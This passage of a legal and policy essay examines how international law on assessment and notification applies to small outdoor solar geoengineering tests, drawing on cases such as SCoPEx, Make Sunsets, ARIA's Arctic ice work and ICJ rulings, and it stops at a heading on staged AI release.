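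The zone began at 10 km and could narrow to 5 km after a year and later to 2 km, according to *Ecuador-Colombia Settlement Won’t End Spraying* (Global Issues, 2013, reprinted from the news agency IPS). A year later the joint committee concluded that 5 km would be enough, according to *Colombia can fumigate closer to Ecuador border* (Gillin, 2014). Colombia also agreed to pay $15 million in compensation.

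This settlement would be a good model for sea-salt spraying near a coast. The governments had to agree only on whether drift was happening, not on whether it was harmful, and their own scientists checked for it together. Colombia had to start spraying far from the border and could move closer only if the checks found no drift across it. The same rule would not work for the stratosphere, where a 10 km buffer is meaningless and a ban on all drift would prohibit every release. The settlement also neglected the public. IPS reported that its secrecy further angered people who had lived under the spraying, and that farmers worried about the shrinking buffer zone.

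### Notice to every state

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) prepared a notification system open to all countries. Experts from 26 governments met in Geneva in September 1979 and agreed on a draft, published as WMO/UNEP (1979). In April 1980 UNEP's governing council adopted provisions on the subject, which appear in UNEP's *Weather modification* (1980).

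The experts' draft recommended that states notify "all concerned States", directly or through WMO, of planned weather modification likely to affect their territory. It also recommended that states assess the environmental consequences, share the results and consult on request. The draft did not require the effect to be significant or even harmful. According to the report, one view at the meeting was that neither word should be used "given the state of the art", although effects that a state could reasonably judge too small to notice would not count.

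This reasoning applies well to solar geoengineering. When scientists cannot yet say how much harm a technique may do, a threshold of significant harm requires officials to make a judgement that nobody can make reliably. Under the 1979 threshold, they need only judge whether there will be a noticeable effect. That threshold would still exempt the release of a few kilograms of chalk, but it would probably cover a large stratospheric experiment well before anyone could prove significant harm.

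The experts chose recommendations because they thought the science was too immature for binding rules. Under the draft, states should give notice only "to the extent possible". Brazil recorded a reservation to protect its sovereign rights over natural resources. The definition of weather modification lists purposes such as changing rainfall or cloud cover, and a government could dispute whether cooling the planet counts as one.

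Sending one notice through a UN body is much simpler than writing to 190 foreign ministries, and the state of origin does not have to guess which states might be affected. The notice also reaches poorer countries that would not otherwise hear of a test. But a foreign ministry that would have answered a letter may overlook a general circular, and a UN body can turn a technical notice into a political debate. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) would need a clear mandate from its members before it could do more than pass on the information.

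A public register reaches the most people, including scientists who may notice an error that governments have missed. Under the 1979 draft, states would be asked to supply information to WMO for regular reports, and WMO's *Register of National Weather Modification Projects* (1990) shows that such a register is feasible. WMO compiled it from information sent to its secretariat, so it omitted any project that nobody reported.

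A register cannot replace notification where customary law requires it. Article 8 obliges the state of origin to give the information to the affected state, but posting it on a website leaves other states to find it. The Court was similarly strict in 2010, when it refused to count information from the mill companies as notification.

The three methods of notification suit different experiments. A public register entry made before the release is enough for a few kilograms of familiar particles. For spraying near a coast or a launch near a border, the government should also write to its neighbours. A fixed distance should determine when this duty applies, so that nobody has to argue about harm first. Reflective's proposed 25,000-tonne experiment would justify a notice to all states through WMO or another UN body, even if the assessment found no significant risk. If the assessment did find a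 significant risk, the government would still have to write to each country at risk and offer it consultations.

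## What was done before real tests

Every outdoor test so far has been so small that customary international law probably required little more than a preliminary written assessment. Funders, landlords, a balloon operator and domestic regulators made most of the important decisions. Jinnah and Dove (2025), in *Solar radiation management*, dispute the common description of the field as ungoverned and find quite a rich set of governance arrangements.

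SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments Tracker* lists 14 projects, including cancelled and planned ones. SRM360 compiled it from government records, company statements, project reports and scientific papers. It covers only methods that could cool the planet by at least one degree, which is presumably why it omits the sea-ice experiment that ARIA funds in Canada. The table below includes that experiment and shows where the projects stood in late 2026.

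| Test | Material | Place | Who approved it | Assessment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | About 150 litres of water | Norfolk, England | Research council, advised by a panel | Panel satisfied on safety and legality | Cancelled in 2012; nothing released |
| SCoPEx | 100 g to 2 kg, mainly chalk; none on the equipment flight | Kiruna, Sweden (equipment flight) | Needed Harvard's committee and the Swedish Space Corporation | Published legal memo on the equipment flight | Flight called off in 2021, project ended in 2024; nothing released |
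| SATAN | A few hundred grams of sulphur dioxide | Buckinghamshire, England | The organisers | None known | Released in 2022 |
| Make Sunsets | A few grams of sulphur dioxide per balloon at first | Mexico, then the United States | No authorisation in Mexico; reporting duty in the United States | None known | More than 200 balloons released |
| Alameda | Sea-salt spray | California | The university and its host museum | City commissioned one after the start | Stopped by the city in 2024 |
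| Great Barrier Reef | Sea-salt spray | Australia | Marine park authority | Through the permit process | Continuing with ARIA funding |
| ARIA's sea-ice test | Sea water pumped onto ice | Nunavut, Canada | Canadian authorities and ARIA | Published screening and legal reviews | First ARIA-funded season in 2026 |
| ARIA's other tests | Sea water, electric charge, or dust in a sealed container | Britain, Australia and possibly elsewhere | ARIA must approve each one | Must be published before the start | No British site confirmed by April 2026 |
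| Stardust | Particles kept inside an aircraft | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None known | No current plans for outdoor tests |

### Two British balloons

SPICE was a British university project funded by the research councils. In 2011 its engineers planned to float a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a hose. They wanted to see how a tethered hose behaves in the wind, because a much longer one might someday carry particles to the stratosphere.

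The research council would release the money only after an independent panel had judged the plan against five criteria. The panel was satisfied that the test was safe and legal, but wanted more work on the other three criteria, which concerned how the team explained its purpose, where the technology might lead, and what the public thought. The council postponed the test that September. In May 2012 the team cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application by people connected with the project.

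The SPICE experiment would have released about a bathful of water, which could not have harmed anyone in Norfolk or the Netherlands. An assessment limited to physical harm would not have stopped it, but the funder's conditions covered much more than harm.

Ten years later a much smaller group released sulphur dioxide without any comparable review. Andrew Lockley, an independent researcher, worked with the company European Astrotech on a balloon project, SATAN (Stratospheric Aerosol Transport and Nucleation). In September 2022 their balloon carried a few hundred grams of the gas into the stratosphere, mainly to test low-cost, recoverable and reusable equipment. The public learned of the flight from the press the following March. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* states that ARIA never funded SATAN, which others developed before ARIA's programme began.

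Half a kilogram of sulphur dioxide would produce a forcing of about 0.0001 microwatts per square metre, so Britain had no need to notify anyone. But Britain has no law requiring people to report weather modification in advance, and officials had no routine way to learn of the launch in time to check it.

### Harvard's flight over Sweden

Harvard researchers first proposed SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, in 2014. According to SRM360's *SCoPEx*, they planned to use a balloon to release 100 g to 2 kg of particles, mostly calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. They would then measure how the plume mixed and spread, and compare the results with computer simulations.

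The flight planned for June 2021 would have released nothing. Few balloons with propellers had flown in the stratosphere, and the Keutsch Group, the Harvard team in charge, wanted to test the steering, power and communications first. The team chose Sweden partly because an American operator had dropped out and no other could offer an early-summer launch with a landing on dry land.

Harvard's independent advisory committee had to recommend the flight before the Swedish Space Corporation, a state-owned company that runs the launch site, would decide whether to allow it. The company's *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) required the flight to be "legally compliant and ethically appropriate". The company had also begun discussions with Swedish authorities.

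Harvard was well prepared on the law. Its Swedish lawyers, Setterwalls, wrote a memorandum in February 2021, which Harvard published. According to World Law Group's *Sweden* (2021), they concluded that the flight would have no significant environmental impact under Swedish law and that no international conventions applied to it. The memorandum is close to the written, dated check that a careful government should want, but the lawyers were acting for the organiser, and their conclusions covered only the flight without particles. Sweden would have needed its own check before Harvard released any particles.

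In late February the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that Harvard cancel the flight. The opposition had little to do with the flight's physical effects. The council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned that the technology carried risks of catastrophic consequences. The council also wrote to three Swedish ministries, according to its *Petition*.

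The flight was cancelled at the end of March. SRM360 attributes the cancellation to the Swedish government, but the company's statement, quoted by The Harvard Crimson (2021), describes a decision by the company "in agreement with Harvard". The Saami Council also calls it a joint decision. The accounts may differ because the company is state-owned.

Harvard's committee recommended suspending all equipment flights in Sweden until it had consulted the public there, including Indigenous people. That consultation never took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

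### What the committee learned

Talati, a former co-chair of the committee, thinks Harvard set it up too late. By then, the researchers had been working on the design for several years and had intended to fly in the United States. When the flight moved to Sweden, nobody had yet asked the people living near the launch site what they thought.

Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the committee for a time, writes in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that it looked like an afterthought to outsiders, and that some accused Harvard of creating it to justify the project. The committee and the researchers also struggled to agree on which of them should run the public consultation.

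The committee reviewed funding, scientific merit and legal compliance, and designed a process for public engagement. Talati considers this working method a foundation for later experiments, although Harvard did not use all of it.

One of the project's lead investigators drew a different lesson. Bedsworth quotes him as saying that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way". His reaction is understandable, since the team had published its plans and its legal advice and submitted to a committee, and still could not test a propeller. Bedsworth fears this outcome most, because other researchers may also conclude that secrecy is safer.

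### Make Sunsets in Mexico

In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets launched two balloons from Baja California, each holding a few grams of sulphur dioxide. He had no instruments that could show whether they reached the stratosphere. Luengo (2025), in *Spraying the Skies*, notes that he had not consulted the public or obtained government authorisation.

In January 2023, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments in the country. It complained that the company had acted without notifying the government and the surrounding communities or getting their consent.

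Mexico complained that a foreign company had not asked permission to operate on Mexican soil. Mexico was the state of origin, so this was not a dispute over notification between states. The few grams released posed no risk abroad, and the launches mainly exposed a gap in Mexico's rules, which the ministry then promised to close.

### Ten days' notice in the United States

Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States. There, the federal Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972 and its regulations require anyone planning to modify the weather to report to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at least ten days before starting. The regulations expressly cover releasing gases, dusts or aerosols to change how the Earth or its clouds exchange solar radiation. Anyone who knowingly breaks the law can be fined up to $10,000.

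The law does not require a permit or an assessment of the release, and NOAA cannot use it to refuse a launch. Federal aviation rules add little, because they exempt most small balloons with payloads under four pounds (1.8 kg). A federal official learns of a launch in time to screen it for harm abroad, but neither the law nor the aviation rules require that screening.

In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a different law, the Clean Air Act, to demand information from Make Sunsets. The Act regulates sulphur dioxide as a pollutant, and the EPA was concerned about domestic air quality. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their greenhouse gases, and these customers may have been a larger part of the controversy than the company's emissions. According to UC Santa Cruz, Sikina Jinnah, a political scientist who co-chaired Harvard's committee,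 told the New York Times that nobody had validated the company's claims. She also thought the company was making legitimate research harder.

DW reports that the company's website lists 213 balloons so far, and that a climate charity considers the quantities too small for any measurable benefit. Later balloons have carried more gas than the first two, but even if all 213 had carried a kilogram, the total would be about a fifth of a tonne.

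### Bans in American states

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) reports that many American states have considered banning outdoor research or deployment since 2024, and that Tennessee and Florida have enacted deployment bans. Some of the bills treat solar geoengineering as the same thing as "chemtrails", a term based on the false belief that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying.

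Tennessee's law applies to anyone who releases a substance for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. It sets no minimum quantity, so a company that sells cooling could break the law by releasing a single gram. A university that released a kilogram of chalk only to measure how particles clump might have a defence, because it would not be trying to affect the sunlight, but a prudent university would probably run the experiment elsewhere. Violating Florida's law is a felony.

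These bans are almost the opposite of the duty of prevention, because a state legislature can prohibit a release solely because of its purpose, even if it is harmless. A ban prevents tests in that state from causing harm abroad, but it produces no information about risk, and researchers can run their tests in another state.

### Salt spray in California and Australia

In April 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying tiny sea-salt particles along the deck of the USS Hornet, a former aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They were testing whether their sprayer produced particles of the right size for brightening clouds, and were not yet trying to brighten any.

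The city council learned of the project from the New York Times, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. The city, which leases the site to the museum, told the team to stop, saying the experiment violated the lease. Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk to the community, but about two months after the first spraying, the council voted unanimously against letting the experiment continue.

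Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that residents worried about their health and a lack of transparency. One speaker at the council meeting accused the organisers of going to great lengths to avoid scrutiny until the project was running. Bedsworth considers the experiment well designed, but attributes the vote partly to the lack of genuine public engagement. The consultants' report might have persuaded more people if they had read it before the spraying started. The university has not announced plans to resume outdoor tests.

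Australian researchers have been spraying sea water over the Great Barrier Reef since 2020 with much less trouble. They want to know whether brighter clouds could shade the corals during heatwaves. The government's reef restoration programme originally paid for the work. Such research needs permission from the authority that manages the marine park.

ARIA, which is now funding the next stage, notes that the project already has established site requirements and relationships with local communities, which the team in Alameda lacked. The project's purpose probably helps too, since Australians who care about the reef can see what they might gain. The nearest foreign coast is hundreds of kilometres from most of the reef, so a brief check should rule out significant harm abroad.

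### ARIA's conditions in practice

ARIA designed its £56.8 million programme with the earlier cancellations in mind. In its 2024 call for proposals, reproduced in *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2026), ARIA tells teams to use the smallest scale and shortest time needed for a statistically sound result. The disturbance must stay within the range of known, harmless natural events or commonly accepted human activities.

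The call also barred teams, by default, from patenting what they invented with ARIA's money. ARIA now allows teams to file patents, but they must let anyone use them for research without charge. A rule of this kind might have prevented one of SPICE's problems.

The first outdoor experiment to go through the whole process thickens Arctic ice and involves no particles. Two teams pump sea water onto the ice in winter, where it freezes, in the hope that the thicker ice will last longer and reflect more sunlight. Real Ice works near Cambridge Bay in the Canadian territory of Nunavut, and Arctic Reflections works near Qikiqtarjuaq, off Baffin Island.

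Nunavut already had a permit system for research. A planning commission receives each proposal and decides whether it needs screening, and an impact review board does the screening. In October 2023 the board decided that Real Ice's project needed no full review because it was unlikely to have significant adverse effects or cause significant public concern. The board recommended 32 conditions. The federal minister never replied, which counted as acceptance under Canadian law after 15 days.

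The board's question about public concern matters because Nunavut's rules, unlike customary law, let a worried community trigger a full review of a project even if the project is physically harmless.

ARIA's own approval came late in the process. *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (ARIA, 2025) reports that ARIA's oversight committee sent its recommendations on 9 December 2025 and the chief executive approved the funding on 18 December. One of his conditions was that independent lawyers confirm that the teams had followed all relevant laws. Willms & Shier, a Canadian firm, delivered its review of Real Ice on 23 December. Work began in January, which left little time to fix a serious problem.

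The lawyers found that Real Ice's research licence cited the wrong file number, so on paper the team had to follow the conditions set for another company's project on Baffin Island. The error was easy to correct, but neither the licensing office nor the team appears to have noticed it before an outsider read the documents. After comments from Transport Canada, a federal department, Arctic Reflections dropped its plan to leave floating instruments in place over the summer and agreed to remove all its equipment before the ice melted.

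Some of the precautions are stopping rules. For example, if a polar bear comes near the Qikiqtarjuaq site, all work stops until the bear has left. The team also scheduled its pumping for February, before ringed seals give birth.

ARIA accepted the review board's screening reports as the independent environmental assessment that its rules require. That seems fair for a small patch of ice, but the Real Ice report dated from 2023. In August 2025 the planning commission exempted the 2026 season from a new screening, reasoning that extending the project and adding monitoring did not change its general scope. ARIA expects the treated area to start at 0.1 square kilometres and, if the communities agree, to grow to up to one square kilometre. The effects would still be local, but the exemption shows how easily a programme can grow without a new assessment.

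ARIA's remaining experiments are at a much earlier stage. ARIA (2026) reported in April that it had not confirmed any location in Britain. The plans are modest:

- **Sea-water spray.** A British team would spray bursts of 5 to 10 minutes and follow them as they drift out to sea. This will not start before 2028 and depends on further funding.
- **Charged fog.** Drones would carry electrodes through a patch of fog about the size of a football field, to see whether electric charge changes how much light the droplets reflect. ARIA expects this in winter 2027, if it approves the test.
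- **Mineral dust.** A solar-powered glider would expose the milligram samples to stratospheric air for anything from hours to weeks before returning with them.

All three must still pass ARIA's review. In the Canadian case, ARIA could build on years of local contact. The same procedure will be harder to carry out in a British coastal town where residents have had no previous interest in the subject.

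### Stardust's aircraft

Stardust has disclosed much less. SRM360's *Stardust* reports that a 2023 investor presentation described low-altitude outdoor experiments with "test particles", which the company had not made public. Stardust later told SRM360 that the experiments tested measuring equipment using commercial materials, such as the white smoke from air shows, and that it did not consider them solar geoengineering experiments. SRM360 lists them anyway because the equipment appeared to be for developing the technology.

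Customary law does not depend on which label is right, and white smoke at low altitude does no harm in other countries. But Stardust has not disclosed where it did the work, so outsiders cannot tell which state should have checked.

At the time, Stardust planned to fly modified jets at about 18 km, draw in stratospheric air and expose its particles to that air inside the aircraft. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, said that any such experiment would be "contained, non-dispersive", and the company promised to publish information about outdoor tests. If nothing leaves the aircraft, there is no plume to assess. SRM360 cites later reporting that Stardust has no current plans for outdoor tests.

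*A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company revealed that its particles are made mainly of silica, in six studies it intended to submit for peer review. Until then, outside scientists could not examine the particles' effects on health or ozone for themselves. Publication makes proper screening possible, but a government should still wait for peer review.

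According to Heatmap, Yedvab claims that the technology will be ready to deploy by the end of the decade. A government probably could not buy it responsibly without a release of some size first. Unlike the flights with sealed particles, that release would need a full check for harm abroad.

### Do such small tests need rules of their own?

*Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024), written by ten members of Harvard's committee, argues that they do. It contends that standard rules, set in advance and preferably by a central body, would reduce tensions like those that surrounded SCoPEx. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary of the main proposals, a public body with enforcement powers would oversee experiments, advised by a board drawn from different groups, and the UN Environment Assembly could lead the international part. Universities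 and funders would enforce research standards, and privately funded projects would undergo rigorous scientific review.

Others would apply only the ordinary rules to very small tests. MIT Technology Review's *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided* (2024) points out that environmental scientists already disperse substances outdoors for many other purposes, provided the tests are safe by some reasonable standard. On this view, burdensome rules discourage responsible researchers and drive the others to work in secret.

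The second view is persuasive on physical safety. Nobody has shown that any of these releases harmed anyone, and a regulator would learn little more from a special permit for a kilogram of chalk than from a general one. But safety concerns did not stop SPICE, SCoPEx or the Alameda test. The SPICE panel and Alameda's consultants both found the physical risks acceptable, and SCoPEx's Swedish flight would have carried no particles, so requiring more or fewer safety permits would not have helped these teams.

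Jinnah and colleagues have a better explanation of why the tests failed, but their own case fits it poorly. SCoPEx had by far the most elaborate oversight and never flew, while SATAN flew with no oversight. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes the same pattern, in which publicly visible experiments have met strong opposition while similar work has advanced in less visible settings. As long as openness is voluntary, researchers who choose it are at a disadvantage.

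A compulsory rule would remove that disadvantage, because operators who now work quietly would also have to give notice of their experiments. The rule need not be burdensome. The American reporting law already requires notice for a release of a few grams, and a government could add a public register and a one-page check for harm abroad. A full committee with public hearings is hard to justify for such a small release, but reasonable for a funded programme with plans to expand.

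### Whether any government told another

The history above includes no case of one state formally notifying another about a test, though it may still have happened. SRM360's tracker lists each project's method, location, starting year, type and status, but not whether governments told each other about it, and foreign ministries seldom publish routine correspondence.

The steps taken were mostly contacts with the host state. The Swedish Space Corporation spoke to Swedish authorities about an American experiment, and Canadian bodies screened a project funded by a British agency. Neither Sweden nor Canada was an affected state in the legal sense.

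Two Indigenous organisations came closer to giving people abroad a voice. The Saami Council represents people in Norway, Finland and Russia as well as Sweden. Before the pumping started in Canada, ARIA's chief executive told his staff to make their best efforts to consult the Inuit Circumpolar Council, whose members also live in Alaska, Greenland and Russia. He was already satisfied that the two local communities had consented, but he wanted to build consent over time. ARIA chose to do this as a funder and was not required to by any customary rule on harm between states.

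If governments sent no notices, the negligible risk is enough to explain why. A few hundred grams of sulphur dioxide pose a risk far below the level at which customary law requires notice. The agreement between Canada and the United States applies regardless of harm, but it would not have covered the Alameda test either, because San Francisco Bay is much more than 200 miles from Canada.

The silence is therefore weak evidence of what states believe the law to be, because a state can accept a duty to speak and still stay silent when that duty does not apply.

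The screening stage provides better evidence of a weak sense of duty. Mexico and Britain apparently had no system that would have brought the first small sulphur releases to an official's attention. Willms & Shier's memorandum for Real Ice covers permits thoroughly, even for drones, but all the authorities it examines are Canadian. One sentence explaining why pumping sea water onto local ice could not harm another country would have completed the check. The omission did no harm here, but the same template would be inadequate for a stratospheric release.

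Governments will probably find larger experiments harder to overlook. Smith's *Field Experiments* (2025) expects such tests to need state sponsors and to involve some form of international governance. It suggests the far south as the best location because tests there would be politically simpler, though technically harder. If a state sponsored Reflective's 10-tonne release and told nobody, other governments could still attribute its silence to the low risk. That explanation would be much harder to believe for the 25,000-tonne experiment, especially if the sponsor had not published an assessment.

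## What follows when a state skips a step

A state that fails to make an assessment or send a notice it owes has broken international law, even if the test harms nobody. Another state can protest, ask for information and sometimes go to court, though it may not get much there.

### What Nicaragua won

In December 2015, four years after Nicaragua sued over the road, the International Court of Justice unanimously declared that Costa Rica had breached its duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment (EIA). The Court considered this declaration a sufficient remedy.

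Nicaragua also asked the Court to order Costa Rica to stop its wrongful acts. The Court declined because it found that the missing EIA was not affecting Nicaragua's rights and was unlikely to do so (paragraph 225). It also refused to order Costa Rica to restore the area or pay compensation, because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm (paragraph 226). Finally, it declined to forbid future building without an EIA, because it saw no reason to suppose that Costa Rica would ignore the judgment (paragraph 227).

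Nicaragua also argued that sediment from the road was a physical invasion of its territory. The Court found this unconvincing because Costa Rica had not exercised any authority or carried out any activity there (paragraph 223). A court would probably reject the same argument from a country that objected to harmless particles landing on its soil.

If a government skipped a required environmental impact assessment for a single release and no harm followed, the most another state could expect is a public finding that the government broke the law. Opponents at home could still cite that finding, and it would make a second unassessed release much harder for the government to defend.

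A state might face stronger remedies if its programme still had several seasons to run. In its 2025 advisory opinion, the Court stated that the duties to stop a breach and not repeat it apply whether or not there was harm (paragraph 445). Stopping a breach may require a state to revoke administrative measures (paragraph 447), and a test permit is such a measure. Another state could ask the Court to have the permit revoked pending an assessment of the remaining releases. The 2015 refusal would not necessarily prevent this, because the Court based it on the absence of any continuing effect on Nicaragua. The complaining state would still have to show that the remaining releases carried a risk of significant harm.

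Compensation requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and the damage (paragraph 436). If a container broke open over a lake in a neighbouring country, that country could probably prove the link and then claim for damage to the lake itself as well as for its clean-up costs. A country that blamed a drought on a stratospheric release would have a far weaker case.

### Can a state breach the duty of prevention without causing harm?

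The road judgment seems to contradict Sulyok's statement that no court had found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty of prevention where no material harm had occurred. She accepts that such a breach is possible.

The two can be reconciled if "prevention" means only the substantive duty to take precautions. The Court dismissed Nicaragua's claim under that duty because Nicaragua had not proved harm (paragraph 217). It did not examine whether Costa Rica had built the road carelessly. In this narrow sense, Sulyok is right about the road case.

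However, Sulyok herself writes that the duty to carry out an EIA is traditionally part of prevention. If so, the road judgment is a clear example of a forward-looking breach without proven harm. The Court took this wider view of prevention in its 2025 opinion. Her statement should therefore be limited to substantive breaches.

The distinction matters when a state decides what to claim. If it argues that a test was reckless but cannot show damage, the 2015 judgment is an unfavourable precedent. The Court stated in 2025 that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act causes harm (paragraph 433), but it has not yet applied that principle to careless conduct of this kind. A claim that the government should have carried out an EIA is much safer than a claim of recklessness without proof of damage.

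### Who may complain

A state that suffers harm from a test, or faces a particular risk of it, can complain on its own behalf. For example, if a ship sprays salt beside a foreign reef, the state that owns the reef can complain.

The 2025 opinion may allow other states to complain as well. The Court found that the duties to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases are owed to the international community as a whole, or *erga omnes* (paragraph 440). Any state may therefore demand that a breach stop and not happen again. An uninjured state cannot claim reparation for itself, but it can ask for it on behalf of the injured state (paragraph 443). According to a chapter in *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (edited by Tigre, Bönnemann and De Spiegeleir, 2025), scholars had long argued for this kind of collective enforcement.

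The Court's conclusion mentions only greenhouse gases because the General Assembly had asked about those, but its reasoning applies more widely. The Court relied on the interest that all states share in the atmosphere and the high seas, and that interest does not depend on whether the danger comes from carbon dioxide or sulphur. The Court also specifically named the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, which governs outdoor tests. It would be odd if every state could object to a coal policy that warms the climate but not to an aerosol programme that alters rainfall.

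The finding does not plausibly cover a small test. It only lets more states complain once there is a breach, and a government that allows a release of 2 kg of chalk owes nobody an EIA. According to the Court, even emissions that are insignificant in isolation can engage the duty of prevention (paragraph 277). That reasoning applies less readily to small tests than to greenhouse gases, which build up in the air from every country over many decades. A few kilograms of particles fall out within a year or two, and there have been far too few tests for their effects to add up. There would be a stronger case for applying it to a planned series of growing releases.

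Collective enforcement could matter most on the high seas. Cloud brightening far from any coast might damage marine life without injuring any particular country, and then no state could complain on its own behalf.

A country outside the area at risk would have more trouble complaining that it received no notice. At most, it could object that the government had not notified the countries inside that area.

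### Getting a case heard

A state with the right to complain can take another state to the International Court of Justice only if both have consented to the Court's jurisdiction. In a 1995 case about East Timor, the Court held that this applies even when a duty is owed to everyone.

States can consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in a treaty or in a general declaration. Nicaragua relied on both when it sued Costa Rica over a road, and Costa Rica did not object. Most countries have made no general declaration, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s.

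A declaration can also contain exceptions. When Australia sued over nuclear tests, France's declaration excluded disputes about "activities connected with national defence". Australia therefore relied mainly on a 1928 treaty, which France considered obsolete. France withdrew from both in January 1974, while the case was pending. This made new cases harder to bring but did not end the existing one. A government that expected lawsuits over solar geoengineering could take the same precaution before its first large release.

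The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offers a partial way round this obstacle. *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea the Southern Bluefin Tuna*, a commentary on a 1999 fishing case, explains that parties to the convention agree in advance to compulsory settlement of disputes about it. The United States is not a party. The convention also requires parties to assess activities that may seriously harm the marine environment. A complaint about a ship spraying salt would fall under this duty fairly easily, while a complaint about a balloon over land would be harder to connect to the sea.

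The General Assembly can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion without the consent of the state responsible for the test. The opinion would not be binding, and the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change took more than two years. Tigre and colleagues suggest that people may also use the 2025 opinion in domestic courts. This could be the quickest route in a country whose judges can suspend a permit.

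The complaining state then has to prove its case, usually with much less information than the government that allowed the test. Nicaragua had this problem even though the road it complained about was in plain view. Its claims about the riverbed rested on models without supporting measurements, and it could not say precisely which fish the road had harmed. During the hearings it shifted from arguing that the road had damaged the river's wildlife to arguing that the road risked doing so. The Court dismissed its separate warnings about future toxic spills as speculative.

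Evidence about a stratospheric test would be even harder to obtain, because nobody outside a balloon project can see what the payload contains or how its particles react with ozone. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice allowed a state to rely more freely on inference when another state controls the evidence, but the inference must still rest on some facts.

Missing documents make it harder for the complaining state to prove harm, but they may help it prove a failure to assess. If the size and contents of the release are known and suggest a serious risk, a government that is responsible for the test and cannot produce a written screening is in much the same position as Costa Rica.

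If no court has jurisdiction, an injured state can take countermeasures, which means suspending an obligation it owes to the other state. Countermeasures must be proportionate, and they are risky because a state that is mistaken about the original breach has itself broken the law.

### Stopping a test before it starts

A balloon flight may last only a few hours, so a court's judgment would come years too late to stop it. A state that wants to prevent a release needs provisional measures, which are temporary orders to protect its rights until the court decides the case.

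Australia requested such an order on 9 May 1973. It complained that France was planning more atmospheric nuclear tests and would not disclose their dates or expected size. France refused to take part in the case. It had already told Australia that its tests broke no rule of international law unless damage was proven, and had cited Australian reports that the fallout was not a danger to health.

In its order of 22 June 1973 in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, the International Court of Justice found it enough, by 8 votes to 6, that the evidence did not exclude the possibility of irreparable damage from fallout. Australia did not have to prove damage. The order covered only tests that deposited fallout on Australia, although Australia had requested a complete halt. New Zealand obtained a similar order the same day, according to the Court's summary of the case, *Nuclear Tests (Australia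 v. France)*.

France continued testing regardless. The International Court of Justice (1974) noted in its judgment that Australia had reported two further series of tests, in the summers of 1973 and 1974, and said it had recorded fallout from them on its territory. The Court settled in 2001 that provisional measures are binding, and in 2015 it found that Nicaragua had breached one by digging two channels on disputed land.

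The Court now applies a longer list of conditions. In the International Court of Justice's *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2013), an earlier order in the road case, it set them out as follows:

1. The Court appears, at first sight, to have jurisdiction.
2. The rights that the state wants to protect are at least plausible.
3. The measures requested are linked to those rights and do not prejudge the final decision.
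4. There is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights before the final decision.

Nicaragua met the first two conditions, and the Court accepted that it had a plausible right to receive an EIA. But the Court refused to order Costa Rica to provide one, because Nicaragua was seeking the same thing in the final judgment (paragraph 21). Nicaragua's requests for erosion control and a halt to construction met the third condition but failed the fourth. According to The Tico Times' *International Court of Justice dismisses another Nicaraguan claim against Costa Rica* (2013), the Court found that Nicaragua had not explained how the road threatened particular species.

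A state objecting to a test should therefore ask the Court to suspend the releases, and leave its demand for the EIA to the main case. The request would fail if the test released only a few kilograms of chalk. The state would have a serious argument against Reflective's proposed 25,000-tonne experiment, because nobody can recover the particles once they are in the stratosphere. But an irreversible release does not necessarily cause irreparable harm, so the state would need at least some modelling of how the particles might affect its people or environment.

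The scientific purpose of a test would not protect it. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand objected to Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea voted 20 to 2 to order each of the three countries not to fish experimentally unless the other two agreed or the catch counted towards its own annual quota. Fishing for research kills fish just as commercial fishing does. There is no comparable quota for particles, so a court would have to judge the risk of a release directly. The tuna order lasted only a year, because an arbitral tribunal then found that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order.

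Even provisional measures can take weeks to obtain. The nuclear tests order came 44 days after Australia's request, and the 2013 decision took 63 days. The tuna order took 28 days from New Zealand's request on 30 July, the date given in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Request for the Prescription of Provisional Measures* (1999). The International Court of Justice can act within a day in an extreme emergency, as it did in 1999 to try to stop an execution in the United States, but a small balloon flight would be very unlikely to qualify. The ten days' notice that American law requires would usually be too short for a foreign government to find lawyers, gather evidence and obtain an order. It would have a much better chance of obtaining one against a programme with several field seasons.

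### What has stopped tests in practice

No international court has stopped a solar geoengineering test. Decisions by the organisers, a launch-site operator and a city council ended SPICE, SCoPEx's Swedish flight and the Alameda spraying. Governments have also put pressure on the whole field. Sulyok reports that Switzerland withdrew a proposal on research at the UN Environment Assembly in 2024 after African countries opposed it. Funders, landlords and local authorities can act within days and do not have to prove significant harm abroad, but they would have much less influence over a well-funded company with its own aircraft and a willing host government.

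## What these rules offer for releasing AI systems in stages

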